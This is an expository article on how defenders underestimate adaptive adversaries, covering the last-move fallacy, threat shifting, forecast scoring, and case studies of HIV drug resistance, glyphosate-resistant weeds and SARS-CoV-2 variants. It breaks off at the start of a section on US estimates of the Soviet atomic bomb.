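# Underestimating how fast adversaries adapt: pathogens, weapons, software and AI forecasts

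## What it means to underestimate an adversary's adaptability

Anyone who defends against a disease, an army or a computer intruder has to forecast how well the defence will hold. They underestimate the adversary's adaptability if they forecast as if it will stay roughly the same, or will change more slowly, less, or in a different direction than it then does. People make this error in medicine, farming, military planning and computer security, and AI forecasters now argue about whether they make it too. These fields share little vocabulary, so a few terms need defining first.

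An *adversarial system* is anything that changes in ways that defeat the measures people take against it, whether or not it intends to. Examples include a bacterium and a military general staff. A *countermeasure* is a step someone takes to defeat a weapon, drug, defence or test. *Adaptation* is a change in an adversarial system that restores or increases its success against a measure. A *static forecast* holds the adversary's behaviour and abilities fixed after the defender acts.

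A static forecast is sensible for some hazards. Seismologists can estimate from historical records how often large earthquakes occur, and that estimate remains just as good after engineers strengthen bridges. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) contrasts such hazards with terrorism, where the probability of an attack on a given target changes as defenders harden it. According to the Council, analysts who ignore this response can overestimate a defence's value if attackers can switch to other targets or methods, or underestimate it if the defence would deter attackers altogether.

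A hazard can change without responding to defences. The Council also notes that climate change and urban growth can make old records of natural hazards misleading, but a hurricane does not alter course because a town has built a sea wall. In its lexicon of risk terms, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) uses "adaptive risk" for threats that people cause on purpose, since people can alter their behaviour in reaction to protective measures. This term is narrower than "adversarial system" because it leaves out germs and weeds. DHS also warns that analysts get a poor estimate of the danger if they imagine a building with no security but hold the terrorists' plans constant, because terrorists would respond to the missing guards as well.

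The most common version of this mistake is called the *last-move fallacy*, a name that comes from Cold War arguments over missile defence. It is the assumption that an adversary will not respond to one's latest measure. The Last Word on Nothing's *The Fallacy of the Last Move HA!* (2025) traces the idea back to at least 1969 and the writings of Herbert York, who had been the Pentagon's first director of defence research. Lakoff and York (1989), in *A Shield in Space?*, called belief in a last move in a technological arms race "a patent fallacy". The 2025 article also recalls an interview with the physicist Sidney Drell, who compared missile defence with the moon landings. Drell said that landing on the moon was a technical problem, since the moon could not launch decoys, put out its lights or run away, whereas a missile shield was a human problem, because the people on the other side would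 build something to get past it.

Some measures go unanswered, because every available response has drawbacks that outweigh its benefits or because the opponent gives up. The fallacy is assuming, without examining the opponent's options, that a measure will go unanswered. A defender who has examined those options and found them all hopeless may be wrong, but has not committed the fallacy.

### Where adaptation comes from

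Adaptation can arise without anyone intending it. Members of a population vary, and when a measure kills most of them, the survivors produce the next generation. *Selection pressure* is the advantage the measure gives to variants that can survive it. *Mutation supply* is the number of new variants the population produces in a given time, roughly its size multiplied by its mutation rate. Suppose one insect in a million carries a trait that protects it from a certain poison. A population of a billion then has about 1,000 protected insects before anyone sprays. If the spray kills all the others and the survivors double in number each generation, the population returns to a billion after 20 generations, and nearly all of it is resistant. Weeds that survive the herbicide glyphosate and new variants of the coronavirus both arose this way. Because selection acts only on present conditions, a population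 can become resistant to a poison that nobody has used yet only by accident.

An opponent who makes deliberate choices can prepare. A government may start work on its response while the other side's weapon is still secret, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. An opponent can also exploit the defender's own analysis. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, construct a case in which a defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker knows the ranking and thinks the attacks near the top are well guarded and those near the bottom are too hard. It therefore picks the middle one, and the two attacks the experts rated most likely never happen. In a second version, the attacker has little idea what will work and copies whichever attack the experts rated most likely to succeed. The experts' prediction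 then always comes true, even if they ranked the attacks at random. Both attackers are hypothetical, so the example doesn't show how often real ones behave like this. It does show that a forecast of a thinking opponent can change its own accuracy, unlike a forecast of earthquakes.

Organisations can also adapt by rearranging themselves. *Explainable multi-agent learning for adaptive terrorist network disruption* cites comparative studies in which networks built on personal contact, such as Mafia-type groups, were more fragile than decentralised ones when the authorities removed selected members, but often recovered faster. A defender who measured only the initial damage would be misled about which kind of network is more resilient.

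Some defences face many attackers at once. Thousands of people may be trying to get past the same spam filter, most of them with little skill and no connection to one another. If each of *n* attackers independently has a probability *p* of finding a way through, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand, 1,000 attackers have about a 63% chance of producing a success, and 5,000 have a better than 99% chance. Once one has found the gap, others can copy or buy the method. It is therefore a mistake to judge the threat by the typical attacker rather than by how many are searching and how fast a discovery spreads.

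In practice these sources of adaptation mix. Criminal gangs choose their methods deliberately, but the police also catch the gangs that choose badly, so the remaining gangs' methods become more common even if no one understands why they work.

### The rate, the route and the ceiling

A small invented example shows what a static forecast can cost. A defence stops 90% of attempts, and attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, spread evenly. The static forecast is 100 successes a year, indefinitely. Now let the attackers adapt, so that the share stopped halves every six months: 90% on the first day, 45% after half a year, 22.5% after a year. With *t* in years, the share stopped is 0.9 × 2^(−2t), and the number of successes in the first year is

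$$1000\int_0^1\left(1-0.9\cdot 2^{-2t}\right)dt = 1000\left(1-\frac{0.9\times 0.75}{2\ln 2}\right)\approx 513$$

The forecaster had the defence's starting performance exactly right and was still wrong by a factor of five. Changing the assumptions gives other totals:

| What happens to the share stopped | Successes in year 1 | Successes in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 90% (static forecast) | 100 | 100 |
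| Halves every two years | 239 | 462 |
| Halves every six months | 513 | 878 |
| Halves once in six months, then stays at 45% | 450 | 550 |

A forecaster who expected adaptation, but at the pace of a halving every two years, would have predicted 239 successes and seen 513. Misjudging the rate of change is a more reasonable mistake than the static forecast, but it may harm the defender about as much.

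The last row concerns the *ceiling*, the level of success at which adaptation stops. Ceilings exist because adaptation has drawbacks and limits. Resistance may slow an organism's growth, for example, or a rival may run out of money. Ceilings are hard to estimate from the early record. In the two bottom rows, the first six months are identical and the first-year totals differ by only about an eighth, but in the second year one defence lets through 550 attempts and the other 878. A forecaster may therefore expect far too much of the adversary by extrapolating the early decline, or far too little by assuming the decline will soon level off.

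An error about the *route* can be missing from the defender's records altogether. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 attempts move to an unguarded entrance and all of them succeed. The defence still stops 90% of the 400 attempts at the guarded entrance, so 640 attempts succeed in total, but the guards' own figures show only the promised 90% stop rate. Security agencies call this threat shifting. DHS lists four forms: the adversary can delay, pick another target, commit more resources or change the method of attack. NIST's *Threat Shifting*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, applies nearly the same definition to computer security.

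A defence can still be worthwhile when the adversary shifts. The DHS lexicon notes that people often assume shifting has no drawbacks for the adversary, when it may have some. Moving to a new target can take time and money, expose the plotters to more surveillance, or leave them with a less important target. But the lexicon also notes that a barrier can steer attackers towards something more likely to succeed or more destructive than their original plan, so the maximum possible harm can end up higher than it was before the defence.

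Even the figure of 1,000 attempts is an assumption. *Balancing terrorism and natural disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models an attacker who chooses how much effort to make, not just whether to attack. In this model, extra defensive spending can lead the attacker to try harder, but it can also deter attacks. If the defence in the example still stopped 90% of attempts and half the attackers gave up, 50 attempts would succeed, half as many as the static forecast of 100.

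### Telling an underestimate from bad luck

A forecast can miss by chance. If each of the 1,000 attempts had an independent 10% chance of success, about nine yearly totals in ten would fall between 84 and 116, so chance does not explain a total of 513. After one month, though, the defender would have expected about 8 successes and seen 12 or 13, and a constant 10% success rate would produce 12 or more in about one month in eight. By the end of the third month, the count would be near 60 against an expected 25, and luck would no longer be a plausible explanation.

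Most forecasts in this field offer no such monthly count because they concern a single event, such as a rival acquiring a certain weapon. We can still test them by pooling many forecasts and comparing the outcomes with what the forecasters stated. The simplest check uses the *median*, the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to land above or below. Over many forecasts of an adversary's strength, about half of the outcomes should land above the median. If ten independent outcomes all do, either the forecasters were underestimating the adversary or they had bad luck with a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring. For forecasts of dates, underestimation shows up as outcomes that fall before the median date, because the adversary adapted faster than expected.

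Forecasts stated as ranges allow a sharper test. An 80% range should leave about a tenth of outcomes above its top and a tenth below its bottom. Among 20 such forecasts, two outcomes above the range would be normal, while eight or more would happen by chance about four times in 10,000. If too many outcomes fall outside at both ends, the forecasters were overconfident but had no particular tendency to underestimate. The test should also consider the width of the ranges, because a forecaster can avoid every surprise by making them too broad to be useful.

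A common measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance scores 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it does not. Squaring removes the direction of each error, so the score alone cannot show whether someone expected too little of an adversary or too much.

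All of these tests assume that the forecasts are reasonably independent. Ten predictions about one weapons programme, from analysts who read the same reports, may amount to little more than one prediction. The tests also assume that nobody chose the forecasts because of how they turned out, and a single surprise proves little mainly because it may have been chosen that way. Suppose that outcomes land above a good forecaster's range 10% of the time and above a habitual underestimator's range 40% of the time. One such surprise, in a forecast picked at random, multiplies the odds that the forecaster is an underestimator by four. But if a critic searched for a famous failure, the critic would have one to show for either kind of forecaster, so it is almost no evidence about the forecaster's habits.

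The historical record preserves famous failures. Johnson and Madin, in *Paradigm Shifts in Security Strategy*, point out that a state might prevent 99 disasters out of 100 and get attention only for the one it missed. To avoid picking convenient cases, they took an existing list of seven turning points in post-war US security policy and found that nearly all of them followed disasters that the country had neither expected nor prepared for. Using an existing list is better than choosing examples by hand, but a list of upheavals still omits any threat that officials noticed early and dealt with quietly. It therefore supports the claim that big changes tend to follow disasters, but doesn't show how often governments adapt without one.

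A better sample starts from a *reference class*, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. *Superforecasters*, generalists who made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, are known for starting from base rates before they consider the details of a case. The class needs to be chosen carefully when the system is adversarial, because the frequency of past attacks reflects how an opponent behaved against the old defences. A forecaster who carries that frequency forward has made a static forecast, perhaps without noticing. The National Research Council doubts that history will often yield valid attack frequencies for terrorism, partly because terrorists keep responding to what defenders do. A class of earlier countermeasures that records how long each one lasted would at least reflect adaptation.

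Forecast dates can also look too late if only the developments that have already happened are counted. Suppose a group of experts in 2020 gave a median date of 2040 for each of a dozen developments. By 2030, the only ones that can have happened are those that came early. Anyone who scores just those will conclude that the experts' dates were too late, even if half of the dozen eventually arrive after 2040, so the count has to include the forecasts that are still open.

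## How living populations adapt: herbicides, HIV and the coronavirus

Resistance to a drug or herbicide spreads as it did among the sprayed insects in the earlier example, from a few survivors protected by chance copying errors in their genes. The treatment fails sooner if protective variants arise more often or if their descendants outgrow the rest more quickly.

The speed of spread is the easier of these to work out. Perelson and Ribeiro (2013), in *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection*, describe how mutant HIV replaces the ordinary virus when immune cells attack only the ordinary one, and the same algebra works for a drug. Ordinary viruses, *w*, reproduce at rate *r*, and the treatment kills them at rate *a*. Resistant mutants, *m*, escape the treatment but reproduce more slowly, at rate *r*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the cost of being resistant. If we ignore further mutation,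 the ratio of mutants to ordinary viruses grows exponentially:

$$\frac{m(t)}{w(t)}=\frac{m(0)}{w(0)}\,e^{(a-cr)t}$$

Suppose *a* is 0.5 a day and *cr* is 0.1. A mutant that starts at one in 100,000 becomes as common as the ordinary virus in about 29 days. Starting at one in 1,000, it would take 17 days. Rarity therefore delays resistance much less than one might guess, since each factor of ten adds less than six days. Resistance fails to spread only if its harm to the virus outweighs its benefit (*cr* greater than *a*) or if no resistant mutant exists.

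### HIV and the arithmetic of drug combinations

Whether a resistant mutant exists depends on the mutation supply. Suppose a population copies *N* genomes a day, and each copying has a chance *μ* of changing a given base (a single letter of the genome) in one particular way. If errors at different positions are independent, one copying has a chance *μ*ᵏ of producing *k* specified mutations together, so new variants with all *k* arise about *N* × *μ*ᵏ times a day.

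Researchers have measured both numbers for HIV. Perelson and Ribeiro cite an estimate that the virus infects about 10⁸ cells a day in a chronically infected patient, and each infection involves one round of error-prone copying. The error rate they give is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per base, and about two-thirds of those errors swap one base for another. A base can turn into any of three others, so one particular swap has a chance of about 0.7 × 10⁻⁵. *Comparison of the Mechanisms of Drug Resistance*, a review covering HIV and two hepatitis viruses, gives a rate of about 10⁻⁵ for wrongly inserted bases. With *N* at 10⁸ and *μ* rounded to 10⁻⁵, the formula gives:

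| Specified mutations (*k*) | New variants per day | Average wait for one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | About a minute and a half |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100 days |
| 3 | 0.0000001 | 10⁷ days, or about 27,000 years |

HIV's genome has almost 10,000 bases, each of which can change to any of three others, so about 30,000 single-base changes are possible. In an untreated patient, the virus produces all of them every day, along with a few million of the roughly 450 million possible pairs of changes.

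This accounts for much of the history of HIV treatment. Doctors embraced the first effective drug, AZT, after it was licensed in 1987 and gave it alone. According to *Running Loose or Getting Lost*, a review of how HIV mutates, this failed to improve patients' long-term outcomes because resistant strains took over, and lasting control came only with the drug combinations that doctors have used since 1995. Another drug, lamivudine, selects for resistant strains within a few weeks when patients take it alone, as *Computational Study to Determine When to Initiate and Alternate Therapy* notes, and changing a single amino acid in a viral protein can be enough for high resistance. At 1,000 new copies of each single mutant a day, such a strain is almost certainly present before treatment starts. Perelson and Ribeiro report that several quantitative studies found resistance more likely to predate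 therapy than to appear during it, especially if the therapy is strong. But if a patient takes three drugs at once, and resistance to each requires a different mutation, only a virus with all three mutations can resist the whole combination.

The estimated wait of 27,000 years is far too long because the formula counts only variants that acquire all three mutations in a single copying, whereas real viruses can accumulate them one at a time. If a virus with one mutation survives, some of its descendants acquire a second. *Optimal Timing and Duration of Induction Therapy for HIV-1 Infection* simulates this process in an untreated patient. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, viruses with one, two and three resistance mutations made up about 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ of the population before treatment started. The formula gives a frequency of 10⁻¹⁵ for newly made triple mutants, a million times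 lower. Under milder assumptions, the simulated patients usually had no triple mutants, so the result depends heavily on how much resistance mutations slow the virus down.

HIV can also combine existing mutations without new copying errors. Each virus particle carries two copies of the genome. If two different strains infect the same cell, some of the new particles contain one copy from each. In the next cell, the copying enzyme can jump from one copy to the other and produce a genome that mixes the two. *The Determination of HIV-1 RT Mutation Rate* points out that two strains, each resistant to one drug, can produce a virus resistant to several in this way. Uneven drug levels also make resistance easier to develop. Perelson and Ribeiro mention that drugs may penetrate some tissues and cells poorly, and where only one of three drugs is present, the virus needs only one mutation to grow.

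The result is also very sensitive to *μ*, because the formula cubes it. Published error rates for HIV's copying enzyme run from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ per base, and moving *μ* from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ cuts the wait for a triple mutant from 27,000 years to 27. Even at the lower error rate, a million untreated patients would produce one particular triple mutant about every ten days. However, the formula makes the wait too short by ignoring the many mutants that die out by chance or reproduce too poorly to matter.

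Researchers disagree about how much the triple-mutant argument explains the success of combination therapy. *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* cites patient data in which therapy often failed when the virus had just one resistance mutation and remained susceptible to two of the three drugs. If one mutation can be enough, combinations may work mainly by reducing *N*. For instance, treatment that cuts new infections from 10⁸ cells a day to 10⁴ would cut the supply of any single mutant from 1,000 a day to one every ten days. Both explanations rely on mutation supply, but if the benefit comes mainly from a small *N*, missed doses that let the virus population recover are a serious risk even when every drug in the combination still works.

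### Glyphosate and the weeds

The argument that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance to the herbicide glyphosate also assumed that several mutations would have to occur together. Monsanto began selling glyphosate as Roundup in 1974. It kills plants by blocking EPSPS, an enzyme they need to make three essential amino acids. No major crop tolerated it, so for two decades farmers used it mainly where no crop was growing. In 1996 US farmers began planting crops that Monsanto had engineered to survive it, so they could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds.

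*Perspectives on Glyphosate Resistance*, a review published the next year by four Monsanto scientists (Bradshaw, Padgette and colleagues, 1997), explained why weeds had not become resistant. Few plant species tolerated glyphosate naturally, and no one had verified a resistant weed in the field despite a long history of heavy use. Glyphosate also leaves no active residue in soil, so weeds that sprout after spraying never encounter it. Researchers had had limited success selecting resistant crops in the laboratory, even with chemicals that cause mutations. Changes to EPSPS that kept glyphosate from working also seemed likely to make a plant less able to survive. Making resistant crops had taken complex genetic manipulation, which the scientists thought unlikely to happen in nature. *Evolution of Glyphosate-Resistant Weeds*, by Baek, Bobadilla and colleagues, quotes their conclusion that the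 probability of resistance evolving "seems low".

*Thirty years of glyphosate‐resistant crops and weeds* (Alcántara‐de la Cruz, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists at the time estimated the frequency of resistant versions of the EPSPS gene at about 5 × 10⁻⁸, or one plant in 20 million. Monsanto also assumed that strong resistance would require simultaneous changes in at least two codons, the three-letter stretches of a gene that each specify one amino acid, and considered the chance of this close to nil.

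Across enough farmland, even the one-in-20-million estimate that made resistance look remote implies thousands of resistant plants. Suppose a field has ten seedlings of some weed per square metre, or 100,000 per hectare. One resistant plant would then turn up in every 200 hectares. Glyphosate-resistant crops covered 1.7 million hectares in 1996, their first season, enough for about 8,500 resistant plants. By 2014 they covered 179 million hectares, enough for nearly 900,000. The density is invented, and many of those plants would have had only weak resistance.

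Jonathan Gressel, a plant geneticist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, disagreed in print at the time. Green Left's *Weeds could develop resistance to Roundup* (1997) summarises a review in which he pointed out that some crop species already contained plants with varying natural resistance to glyphosate, so weeds probably did too. He also rejected the argument based on glyphosate's short persistence. If all of a weed's seedlings have emerged when the farmer sprays, a herbicide that lasts a day selects for resistance as strongly as one that lasts all season. Weeds had already evolved resistance to paraquat, which is even less persistent in the environment. Gressel wanted a plan for managing resistance before it spread.

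In *Genetic engineering can either exacerbate or alleviate herbicide resistance*, Gressel (1997) favoured engineering crops to tolerate little-used herbicides, because that would relieve the pressure on overused ones, but warned that engineering tolerance to widely used herbicides with a single target would increase that pressure. Gressel also observed that weeds had already evolved resistance to several herbicides that experts had listed as low risk, including glyphosate, and that farmers' continuous use had "engendered the predictable".

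In 1996, before Gressel's warning, researchers in Australia had reported resistant annual ryegrass in a field that a farmer had sprayed ten times in 15 years. The warning was partly a response to this evidence, but Monsanto's researchers had access to it too. The abstract of the Monsanto paper still reports no verified instances of resistance in the field, although the paper cites a 1996 conference paper called "Glyphosate resistance in annual ryegrass".

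A table of first reports in Baek and colleagues' review lists three resistant species by the end of 2000, 14 by 2005, 25 by 2010 and 29 by 2013. Duke, Heap and colleagues counted 53 in 2021 (*How many ways can nature kill the goose*), and Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues give 62 as of September 2025. The figure was still 62 in June 2026, according to *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*.

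The 1997 argument was wrong partly because much of it concerned how hard it is to change the EPSPS enzyme without ruining it, whereas many weeds became resistant without changing the enzyme at all. Palmer amaranth, a pigweed that had been a minor nuisance in the south-eastern United States, evolved extra copies of the EPSPS gene and so made more enzyme than a normal dose could block. At least ten weed species have done this. Horseweed locks glyphosate away in vacuoles, large storage compartments in its cells, where it cannot reach the enzyme or travel to the growing tips. In some populations of a grass called junglerice, a transport protein moves glyphosate out of the cell, and another population breaks it down. Some weeds absorb less of it through their leaves. In one type of giant ragweed, the sprayed leaves wither and drop so fast that the herbicide never reaches the rest of the plant,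 which then regrows. Duke and colleagues conclude that weeds have evolved more mechanisms of resistance to glyphosate than to any other herbicide.

Laboratory researchers had already seen the extra gene copies. Bradshaw and colleagues cited a 1992 paper on glyphosate selecting for duplicated EPSPS genes in cultured carrot cells, but they argued that such intense selection was unlikely to be repeated under normal field conditions. They underestimated selection in the field, which had far more plants than any laboratory and was about to get much more glyphosate.

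They were also wrong to think that the necessary changes to the enzyme had to arrive together. Single-codon changes gave only weak resistance, as Bradshaw's company had expected, but that was enough for some plants to survive and leave descendants, in which a second change could arise. Weed scientists call this "creeping resistance". By 2014 researchers had found only rare, weak single-codon changes, but Sammons and Gaines suggested in *Glyphosate resistance* (2014) that weeds with two might emerge. Researchers have since found a double change in goosegrass, which gives about 25-fold resistance, and a triple change in another pigweed. The formula *N* × *μ*ᵏ leaves out this stepwise route, which is also why the HIV figure is too reassuring. Duke and colleagues think partial resistance also explains why weeds have evolved such a variety of defences against glyphosate. A plant with one partial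 defence can still benefit from another, whereas with several other classes of herbicide one codon change gives 100-fold resistance or more, and there is little advantage in evolving anything further.

Meanwhile, selection pressure grew enormously. The area of glyphosate-resistant crops rose about a hundredfold between 1996 and 2014. Monsanto's patent expired in 2000, prices fell, and by 2018 farmers were applying glyphosate to an estimated 477 million hectares, about a quarter of the world's planted area. Baek and colleagues suggest that even Bradshaw's group may not have anticipated this growth. They may be right about the scale, but Bradshaw's group worked for the company selling the crops, and the two decades without a verified case of resistance came before farmers could spray glyphosate over growing crops. Waterhemp, a pigweed that sprouts late in the season and lives mainly among crops,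 had little exposure to glyphosate before 1996. Researchers first reported resistant waterhemp in 2005, nine years after the engineered crops arrived.

Engineered crops were not the only cause of resistance. Australia has 21 resistant species, more than the United States, even though it grows little of these crops. Almost a fifth of the settings where researchers have reported resistance are vineyards, orchards and other perennial crops.

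The Monsanto researchers were right that glyphosate is harder to resist than most herbicides. The first resistant weed appeared 22 years after the product was introduced, and Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues report that, relative to the area treated, resistance to glyphosate has evolved at a low to moderate rate compared with other widely used types. In a later experiment with a small laboratory plant, mutagenic chemicals produced resistance to two other herbicides in about three plants in 100,000 but produced none to glyphosate. New resistant species appeared at about 3.1 a year from 2004 to 2019 and 1.2 a year after that, probably because most of the species able to evolve resistance have now done so. Hundreds of weed species remain susceptible, and farmers still use glyphosate to kill them. "Seems low" is therefore defensible as a statement about resistance per hectare, but a farmer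 deciding whether to rely on glyphosate alone needed a statement about all the hectares together.

### The slow-mutating coronavirus

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several virologists drew a reassuring conclusion from the virus's low mutation rate. In March 2020, Achenbach reported in *Coronavirus isn’t mutating quickly, suggesting vaccine would offer lasting protection* that scientists had studied more than 1,000 samples of SARS-CoV-2 and seen little change. Viruses from US patients differed from the original Wuhan virus at only about four to ten places. Coronaviruses mutate slowly because they have a protein that corrects copying errors, which most RNA viruses lack. Peter Thielen, a molecular geneticist at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, expected "a single vaccine rather than a new vaccine every year" and compared it with the measles and chickenpox vaccines. Benjamin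 Neuman of Texas A&M University at Texarkana was more guarded and told Achenbach that some diversity might appear if the virus was still around in a year.

It is hard to establish how widely experts shared Thielen's view, because much of the evidence is recollection. In *Two years later, coronavirus evolution still surprises experts. Here's why* (Runwal, 2022), the Cambridge microbiologist Ravindra Gupta explains proofreading and adds, "That's why we thought [SARS-CoV-2] would not evolve very fast". But in *Take a look at SARS-CoV-2's family tree. It's full of surprises* (WNYC, 2022), he recalls that "everyone had been telling us" the virus would not mutate much, and remembers wanting to check. The two accounts do not quite contradict each other, but only in the second is Gupta one of the doubters. Jeremy Luban of the University of Massachusetts remembers colleagues criticizing a March 2020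 grant application to study variants because they thought the virus would not mutate anyway.

In early 2021, Gulf News' *Scientists underestimated COVID-19* reported that Jesse Bloom, an evolutionary biologist in Seattle, had thought it only a matter of time before the virus could dodge antibodies. He had known which mutation was likely to help, but "didn't know it would happen quite this fast". Thielen, by contrast, had expected no important adaptation at all. Paul Duprex, who directs a vaccine research centre in Pittsburgh, told the same reporters that most virologists, if they were honest, had been saying it would probably be fine.

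The first variant of concern, Alpha, appeared in Britain in late 2020 with 23 distinguishing mutations, eight of them in the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. It spread about 50% more readily than the original virus. Beta, from South Africa, could evade some antibodies. Omicron followed in November 2021 with more than 50 mutations, at least 30 of them in the spike.

Genome data show how a virus could mutate slowly and still adapt quickly. *Contributions of adaptation and purifying selection to SARS-CoV-2 evolution* (Neher, 2022) started from 12 million sequences and separated mutations that change proteins from *synonymous* mutations, which don't. Selection has little effect on synonymous mutations, so they accumulate at about the pace of copying errors, which was about six a year within each variant and seven a year across the whole pandemic. In 2021 and 2022 each variant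 gained about six to nine protein changes a year while it circulated, but successive variants moved away from the original virus at about 26 a year. Copying had not become less accurate, and Neher attributes the extra 20 or so changes a year mainly to adaptation during the episodes that produced new variants. Anyone who tracked ordinary chains of transmission, as nearly everyone did in 2020, would have measured the rate within variants correctly but missed the faster change from one variant to the next.

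In *An Atlas of Continuous Adaptive Evolution in Endemic Human Viruses*, Kistler and Bedford (2023) found about 20 amino-acid changes a year per 1,000 positions in S1, the part of the spike that attaches to human cells and that many antibodies attack. That is about seven times the average that Neher measured for the whole genome, and 7 to 10 times the rate in two coronaviruses that cause common colds. It is also 2 to 2.5 times the rate in HA1, the corresponding part of influenza A/H3N2, which biologists treat as the standard example of rapid escape from immunity. S1 changed at about the same rate among Omicron's later descendants, so Omicron's sudden arrival doesn't account for the figure.

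SARS-CoV-2 had a smaller supply of mutations than HIV, but still a plentiful one. Thomas, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Parameter Genomic Evolution of SARS-CoV-2 Across Ten US States*, cite an error rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per base per infection cycle, about a twentieth of HIV's, and an estimate that each infected person produces trillions of virus particles. Multiplying a trillion by a third of that error rate, because each base can change to any of three others, gives about 400,000 copies of any particular single mutation in one patient. Most are never passed on, since a typical infection ends quickly and only a few particles start the next one. But by early 2021 the virus had infected more than 100 million people, so proofreading could hardly have made single mutations scarce.

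In March 2020 almost nobody had antibodies against SARS-CoV-2, so the early samples came from a virus under no selection pressure to evade them. Mutations that evaded antibodies gave the virus an advantage once many people had recovered or received a vaccine. Forecasters who expected the early stability to continue made a static forecast, because they assumed that the virus would respond to a vaccinated population as it had to one with no immunity.

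Thielen's comparison with measles shows the same problem. The measles virus has an RNA genome and no proofreading, so it makes frequent copying errors, yet antibodies still recognise its surface proteins and its vaccine has lasted for decades. Kistler and Bedford also found that the cold coronavirus 229E steadily evolves away from immunity while its relative NL63 does not. They list several influences besides mutation rate, including how much change a surface protein tolerates and where antibodies bind to it. SARS-CoV-2's spike proved able to tolerate a lot of change. Gulf News reported that many scientists had assumed the spike would no longer fit its receptor if it changed too much. Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, said most people would not have expected such flexibility.

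Unusually long infections probably helped too. A Boston man with a severe autoimmune disease carried the virus for five months in 2020. His doctors sequenced it several times and found 21 mutations, concentrated in the spike. Such infections give the virus months to accumulate mutations, often while the patient is receiving antibody treatments that favour resistant versions. Researchers found that the virus in a Pittsburgh cancer patient had deletions, missing stretches of genome that its proofreading cannot repair. No one has direct evidence of how any variant arose, but Neher considers the case for chronic infection strongest for Alpha and Omicron. It would explain why Omicron appeared with dozens of new mutations and no known intermediates. It would also mean that the average infection was a poor guide to how fast the virus could adapt, because a few extreme infections drove most of the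 adaptation.

Thielen's forecast was less wrong about severe illness than about infection. WNYC reported that, as of early 2022, earlier infection or vaccination still gave good protection against hospitalisation with every variant, including Omicron.

### Predicting which mutations will spread

Some researchers had found an important escape mutation before it appeared in a major variant. In the summer of 2020, Paul Bieniasz's group at Rockefeller University repeatedly exposed the spike to antibodies in test tubes and looked at which versions survived. A change at position 484 stood out. Bieniasz recalled that one prominent virologist told the group not to worry about it. Bloom's laboratory identified the same position by testing every possible mutation in the region of the spike that binds to cells and measuring which ones weakened antibodies most. Within months, variants in South Africa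 and Brazil had changes at 484.

Thomas and colleagues analysed 137,059 genomes from ten US states and found signs that selection was favouring change at position 484 in seven of the states. They found such signs in all ten at position 142, which lies outside the region that Bloom's group had tested. Laboratory scans like the Bloom group's are good at identifying single changes that would help the virus, within the region and against the antibodies that researchers choose to test. They don't show when a change will spread. They also test mutations mostly one at a time, so they could not have predicted Omicron's combination of 30 or more mutations in the spike.

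Forecasts based on the virus's family tree did worse when Omicron emerged. By autumn 2021 Delta had displaced nearly every other variant, and Trevor Bedford, a leading analyst of viral evolution, advised surveillance teams to look for more transmissible descendants of Delta in the coming months. The virus did keep adapting, as Bedford expected, but Omicron, which arrived in November, came from a separate branch that nobody had been sampling. Emma Hodcroft, who tracks variants at the University of Bern, told WNYC that other unseen branches could be growing at that moment.

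Biologists can also use large collections of genomes to map where a virus cannot easily change. Neher inferred which mutations are harmful by counting how often rare mutations turned up at each position across hundreds of minor lineages. Outside a few small accessory genes, about half of all protein-altering mutations are strongly harmful and so unlikely to spread, but many others remain possible.

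Kistler and Bedford's atlas addresses the question that mattered most in March 2020, whether a virus is likely to evolve away from immunity. They measured how fast helpful mutations became fixed in 28 human viruses, and set a threshold using six whose behaviour was already known. Ten viruses exceeded it. For the four influenza viruses among them, the ranking matches how often the World Health Organization had to update each part of the flu vaccine between 2012 and 2022, from eight times for the fastest to twice for the slowest. This comparison is retrospective, and the method needs about 12 years of sequences, so nobody can apply it directly to a new virus.

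Related coronaviruses can still supply a reference class. Kistler and Bedford note that in early 2020 no one knew whether these viruses evolve to escape antibodies. Two of the common-cold coronaviruses do and at least one does not, and a forecaster who had known this would have had good reason to doubt that a single vaccine would last. But if that forecaster had also estimated the pace from those relatives, they would have expected SARS-CoV-2's S1 to change 7 to 10 times more slowly than it did.

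Kistler and Bedford expect SARS-CoV-2 to keep evolving faster than seasonal flu, because influenza A/H3N2 has circulated since 1968 with no sign of its evolution slowing. They say people's increasingly varied immunity might slow SARS-CoV-2 somewhat, but they could not judge whether another jump like Omicron would come. In 2022, Neher was also unsure whether the virus would keep evolving in jumps or start changing gradually like influenza, and warned that standard methods of analysing viral family trees understate this uncertainty because the outcome depends so much on rare events.

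## Rival states and battlefields: weapons forecasts and countermeasures

Governments that forecast a rival's weapons rarely see its progress as clearly as biologists can see a virus change by sequencing it every week, because the rival hides its work. They may underestimate how soon the rival will build a weapon, or its ability to defeat a weapon or defence they already rely on. These errors need separate treatment because a secret programme may give no clear sign until its first test, whereas a weapon that is losing its effect leaves a record of misses.

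### The Soviet atomic bomb

US intelligence repeatedly estimated when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, and its estimates got worse as analysts worked on them. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), published in the CIA's historical journal, traces these estimates. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which combined intelligence from other agencies into national judgements, was responsible for them.

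| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Some time from 1950 to 1953 |
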